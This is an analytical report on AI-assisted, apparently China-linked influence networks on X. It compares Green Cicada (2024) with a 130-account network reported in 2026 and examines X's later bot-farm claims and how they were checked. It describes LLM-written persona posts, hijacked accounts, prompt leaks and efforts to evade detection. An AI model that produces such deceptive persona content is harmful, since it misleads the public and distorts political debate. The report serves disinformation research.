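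Green Cicada matches only part of this description. The subjects CyberCX listed include Kamala Harris and voter ID requirements but no congressional candidates. They better fit another activity ODNI described in September, in which Chinese accounts made "small-scale efforts" to engage Americans on divisive issues and spread negative stories about both parties. An operation can do this without preferring a winner, so ODNI's assessment does not conflict with CyberCX's view that the network might become more active before the vote.

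ODNI and CyberCX also used the word "interfere" differently. ODNI used "interference" for attempts to disrupt the running of an election, such as attacks on its computer systems, and "influence" for efforts to shape voters' opinions. CyberCX wrote that Green Cicada might be staged to "interfere" in the election, but everything it described would count as influence under ODNI's definitions.

On the same day as CyberCX's release, Recorded Future's *Malign Influence Threats Mount Ahead of US 2024 Elections* (2024) described other Chinese activity, chiefly Spamouflage, as high in volume and low in impact, with thousands of accounts but very little engagement from real users. Like the analysts who spoke to Fortune, Recorded Future expected China to back neither presidential candidate.

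Two weeks before the vote, American agencies still expected foreign influence efforts to intensify and some of the posts to be AI-generated, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024). They also expected China to continue adapting its messages to events after election day. DFRLab argued that Beijing's larger aim was to wear down trust in American democracy over many years, and that the election was a useful occasion for doing so. If Green Cicada was part of such an effort, its operators had no particular reason to have it ready by November.

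## The similar network reported in 2026

In February 2026, almost eighteen months after Green Cicada came to light, researchers at Clemson University described a much smaller group of AI-assisted accounts on X and presented it as the same operation in *A New Brood: The Return of China's Green Cicada* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026). They thought it "very likely" that the network originated in China and relied on an LLM, because of the coordination between the accounts and the structure of the posts. In the abstract, they do not state how confident they are that Green Cicada has returned, a claim that is harder to establish.

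The network had 130 accounts, of which 62 posed as American, 41 as Filipino and 27 as Australian. These numbers come from Crikey's first story on the findings, which Deceptichum reposted on 2 February, the date of the report. All 27 Australian accounts had been stolen from real people.

### Small talk, praise of China and a campaign against Marcos

The Australian accounts wrote about community events, local politics and outdoor activities. Between these posts they promoted Chinese culture, sometimes by comparing food or fitness habits in the two countries, and China always came out better. They only occasionally posted something that plainly served Beijing's interests. The American accounts wrote about events in particular cities, the Epstein files (records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein) and the work of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The Filipino accounts discussed infrastructure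 and policy.

The small talk was probably meant to make the accounts look real. People who suspect an account tend to look at its earlier posts, and months of remarks about local events are more convincing than slogans alone.

One Australian profile belonged to a self-described "Anarcho communist and all around buzzkill" who posted mostly about Australian politics, LGBTQIA+ rights and life in Ballarat, a city in Victoria. In mid-November 2025 it reposted several Filipino-language posts by Zaldy Co, a fugitive former congressman who was trying to implicate President Ferdinand Marcos Jr in corruption in the Philippines' flood recovery programme. Crikey reported that accounts in all three national groups amplified material about the accusations that month.

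Supposed residents of three countries took up the same accusations at the same time, which is hard to explain without a common operator. A single account in Ballarat reposting Co would be much easier to explain, since its owner might have family in the Philippines. The choice of target is also stronger evidence of purpose than anything in the 2024 network. Green Cicada's accounts had taken both sides of other countries' quarrels, whereas the 2026 accounts praised China and attacked a president whose government disputes China's claims in the South China Sea.

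### The evidence for AI and for China

Some of the accounts showed that they were AI-run by posting prompt leaks, which are malformed outputs that reveal a model's instructions or its request for missing input. One account posted a request to "provide me with the news event" so that it could write a relevant post. The 2026 system therefore based at least some of its posts on news reports, whereas Green Cicada appeared to reword real users' posts, so the two may have worked differently.

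Another account, supposedly American, encouraged people to visit a local farmers' market and attached a picture with the watermark of CCTV, China's state broadcaster. The watermark suggests that the operator, or the program that chose the pictures, drew on Chinese sources, since someone in the United States or Russia looking for a photograph of an American market would be unlikely to find one from CCTV. It is poor evidence of a link to the broadcaster, because anyone can copy a picture from a Chinese website.

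The researchers also had evidence that was not available to outsiders in 2024. In November 2025, X began showing location details on every profile under "About this account". According to the news site Domino Theory, these include the app store through which the user joined and a current location that X works out from IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. For eight of the 130 accounts, the details pointed directly to China. X listed some accounts in the network as connected through the "China Android App".

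Eight accounts are about 6 per cent of the network, but this low share is weak evidence against a Chinese origin. Many of the Australian accounts appeared to be in Australia, which Crikey attributed to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user seem to connect from elsewhere. Some of the Australian labels could also come from stolen accounts. If the app-store entry records where somebody created an account, as Domino Theory describes, a stolen account would still show its original owner's country.

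The eight accounts are fairly strong evidence that the network is connected to China, but not of who runs it. China blocks X on ordinary networks, so Domino Theory argued that accounts reaching it from inside the country without a VPN probably belong to state actors. That reasoning applies to a Chinese IP address, but less well to the app label, because someone could install an app in China and use it abroad. X also warns on some profiles that the country shown may be wrong, as the American broadcaster Michigan Public (2025) reported.

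Linvill told Michigan Public that the location data was useful as additional evidence about accounts already under scrutiny. He and his colleagues had long suspected that Iran controlled some "British" accounts that posted about Scottish independence, and X's new details listed one of them as connected through an Iranian Android app. Similarly, the location data on the eight accounts adds to the evidence from the coordinated posts, the prompt leaks and the watermark. Together, this evidence justifies calling a Chinese origin "very likely".

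Location data does not identify an employer, a limit that The Cipher Brief (2025), an American national security publication, also noted. Crikey reported that the Clemson researchers could not definitively prove that the Chinese government ran the accounts. Australian media had been less careful in August 2024, when at least 37 accounts took part in a bot campaign six days after CyberCX's release. According to Lawfare, headlines across the country led people to believe that a foreign state might be responsible, although nobody had substantiated this.

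### Whether it was Green Cicada again

The researchers base their case for continuity on similarities in phrasing, word counts, hashtag use and network structure, along with the usual signs of AI-written text. The same operator could have produced these similarities, but so could a new operator who had obtained the old software, or an unrelated one who had given a similar model a similar task.

Phrasing, word counts and hashtags do little to distinguish between these possibilities, because LLMs write similar posts when they receive similar instructions. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that promoted people and policies of the second Trump administration. Their operators used each prompt to generate a batch of posts with slightly different wording. Two strangers who each ask a chatbot for a short political post with hashtags will also get similar results,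 and X's limit of 280 characters on free accounts keeps the lengths similar. Prompt leaks are no more distinctive, since the 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren described in 2024 also had them, and that network was possibly American.

The time between the two reports also complicates the comparison. Much better models appeared between the summer of 2024 and the end of 2025, and an operator who kept improving the system would probably have switched to one of them, which should have changed the style of the posts somewhat. If the style stayed the same, the operator may have kept the old instructions or the old model, which would favour continuity between the two networks. But most models may write this kind of post in much the same way, in which case the similarity is very weak evidence of continuity.

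Network structure could be better evidence, since it depends on how an operator sets up the accounts and has them follow and repost one another. Crikey did not specify which features matched. New accounts following or reposting surviving accounts from 2024 would strongly link the two networks. Accounts amplifying one another within each network would be weaker evidence, because many unrelated influence operations do the same.

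Comparing the findings of CyberCX (2024) and Murray and colleagues shows that the two networks also differed in several ways.

| | Green Cicada, August 2024 | Network reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 5,000 accounts, most of them dormant | 130 accounts |
| Account origin | Unknown | All 27 Australian accounts stolen from real people; several showed a complete change of content after June 2025 |
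| Personas | Thin in the two suspected accounts that D'Souza examined | Residents of particular places, with local interests and stolen profile pictures |
| Message | Both sides of political disputes, mainly American ones | Small talk, praise of China, divisive American subjects and accusations against Marcos |
| Material for the LLM | Real users' posts | News events, for at least some posts |

The same operator could have run both networks despite all of these differences. A developer who had tested a system on thousands of poorly disguised accounts might later have run fewer accounts with more care, and a client might have supplied the political aims. If the system improved as CyberCX expected, the 130 accounts may also be only the detectable part of a larger network. But a new operator who started from scratch in 2025 would have produced the same differences.

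The attacks on Marcos don't help decide between them, because other pro-China networks had the same target. In 2024 The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), described accounts on X and YouTube that spread a deepfake video of Marcos appearing to take drugs. ASPI judged the accounts very likely linked to the Chinese government. Balbedina (2025), writing for the Philippine news site PressOne.PH, counted 223 accounts on X that attacked Marcos and promoted his vice president, Sara Duterte. Those accounts posted identical content, a much cruder method than giving each account its own voice. The shared target may only mean that several operators served the same Chinese interests.

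The published similarities make a shared method likely and shared software plausible, but they are too general to show that the same people ran both networks. Better evidence would be accounts that appear in both networks, common servers or logins, or a distinctive instruction that leaked both times. The published leaks share no such wording. The best-known line from 2024 was about following the Chinese government's guidelines, and the one from 2026 was a request for a news event.

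### Little engagement and a quick suspension

Crikey reported that the accounts received little engagement, like most Chinese and Russian fake accounts on X. It also reported that the stolen Australian accounts had an average of 650 followers and that some hijacked profiles had between 3,000 and 68,000. A single account with 68,000 followers would raise the average of 27 accounts above 2,500, so the largest accounts either belonged to the other national groups or were left out of the average. These followers had chosen to follow the original owners, and many may have stopped reading the accounts long before the theft.

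Murray told Crikey that the accounts were joining Western conversations "at a frightening scale". That seems exaggerated for 130 accounts with little engagement, though it may be fair as a warning about what the method could do with more accounts. Fergus Ryan, who studies Chinese influence operations at ASPI, praised the research as careful but thought the operation was small. In ASPI's weekly digest, *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), he compared it with Google's removal of more than 10,000 China-linked YouTube channels in the last quarter of 2025.

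A day after its first story, Crikey reported that X had suspended the network, including all 27 Australian accounts, following Crikey's inquiries. As with most of Meta's list in 2024, X acted only after journalists took an interest. X did not answer Crikey's questions about the network or, according to ASPI, explain the suspensions. It also did not say whether people whose accounts the operators stole would get them back.

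### What X disclosed, and what outsiders could check

A few days before the Clemson report, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted a reply to users who had complained that Chinese-language search on X was unusable. He said the Chinese government flooded the platform with pornographic advertising during political unrest to bury news of events. He also said X believed that Beijing controlled 5 to 10 million accounts, created before the company tightened its sign-up rules.

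Ryan objected in The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) that X had released no data, named no accounts and not explained how it arrived at the number. The claim needed support because ordinary spammers might have been responsible. When pornographic and gambling spam swamped searches for the names of Chinese cities during the 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, it was unclear whether this was censorship or ordinary spammers exploiting popular search terms. In 2023 the journalist Wenhao Ma interviewed activists targeted by similar spam, who did not believe that the state was running it directly.

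Ryan wanted regulators to compel disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires X to assess the risks of manipulation by fake accounts, and he argued that the EU should examine Bier's claim under that law. Australia had no equivalent because its government had shelved a misinformation bill in late 2024. ASPI used to receive Twitter's data, so it has an interest in disclosure, but its request is reasonable because a list of suspended accounts and their posts would let others test a claim without revealing how X detects fake accounts.

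Bier later announced in another post that X had found a man in Pakistan who ran 31 hacked accounts and posted AI-made war videos from them. The Australia Today's *X exposes Pakistan-based AI-created Iranian war propaganda, cracks down on fake accounts* quotes Bier as saying that the motive was mainly money. X can therefore sometimes trace a network to one person and form a view of the motive, which outsiders could not do for either Green Cicada or the 2026 network. The case also shows that people hijack accounts for profit as well as for politics.

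X also gave little detail when it announced on 27 August 2026 that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not link the bot farm to Green Cicada or to the 130 accounts from February, and no published evidence connects them. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* pointed out that X had given no figures for reach and had not explained what the rest of the accounts were doing. DiResta asked whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation.

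Linvill checked a small part of the announcement. He noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in the screenshots X had published, and searched for it on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended accounts. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Many of the posts were links, including several to local news about an auction held by PJM, an American grid operator. Others had AI-generated cartoons of data-centre owners growing rich.

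Linvill called the matter a "non-story" and said that no real people had seen the posts. His evidence covers fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so the others may have drawn more attention. But the posts he found are a poor explanation for American opposition to data centres, because nobody engaged with them in January and the opposition grew months later. Axios reported that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in a University of Pennsylvania survey in early August, up 12 points from February and March.

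Linvill said some of the posts in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's threat report in June. X did not name the accounts or their operators in its announcement, but OpenAI had reported that the operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. The operators had uploaded a document to ChatGPT that set out their aims and described how to create accounts that would escape detection.

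Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. That description fits X as well as OpenAI, since Musk's AI businesses depend on data centres. Linvill could make his independent check only because X had left a searchable hashtag in its screenshots and Clemson had kept the suspended accounts' posts. Outsiders had no comparable way to examine the other 199,800 accounts.
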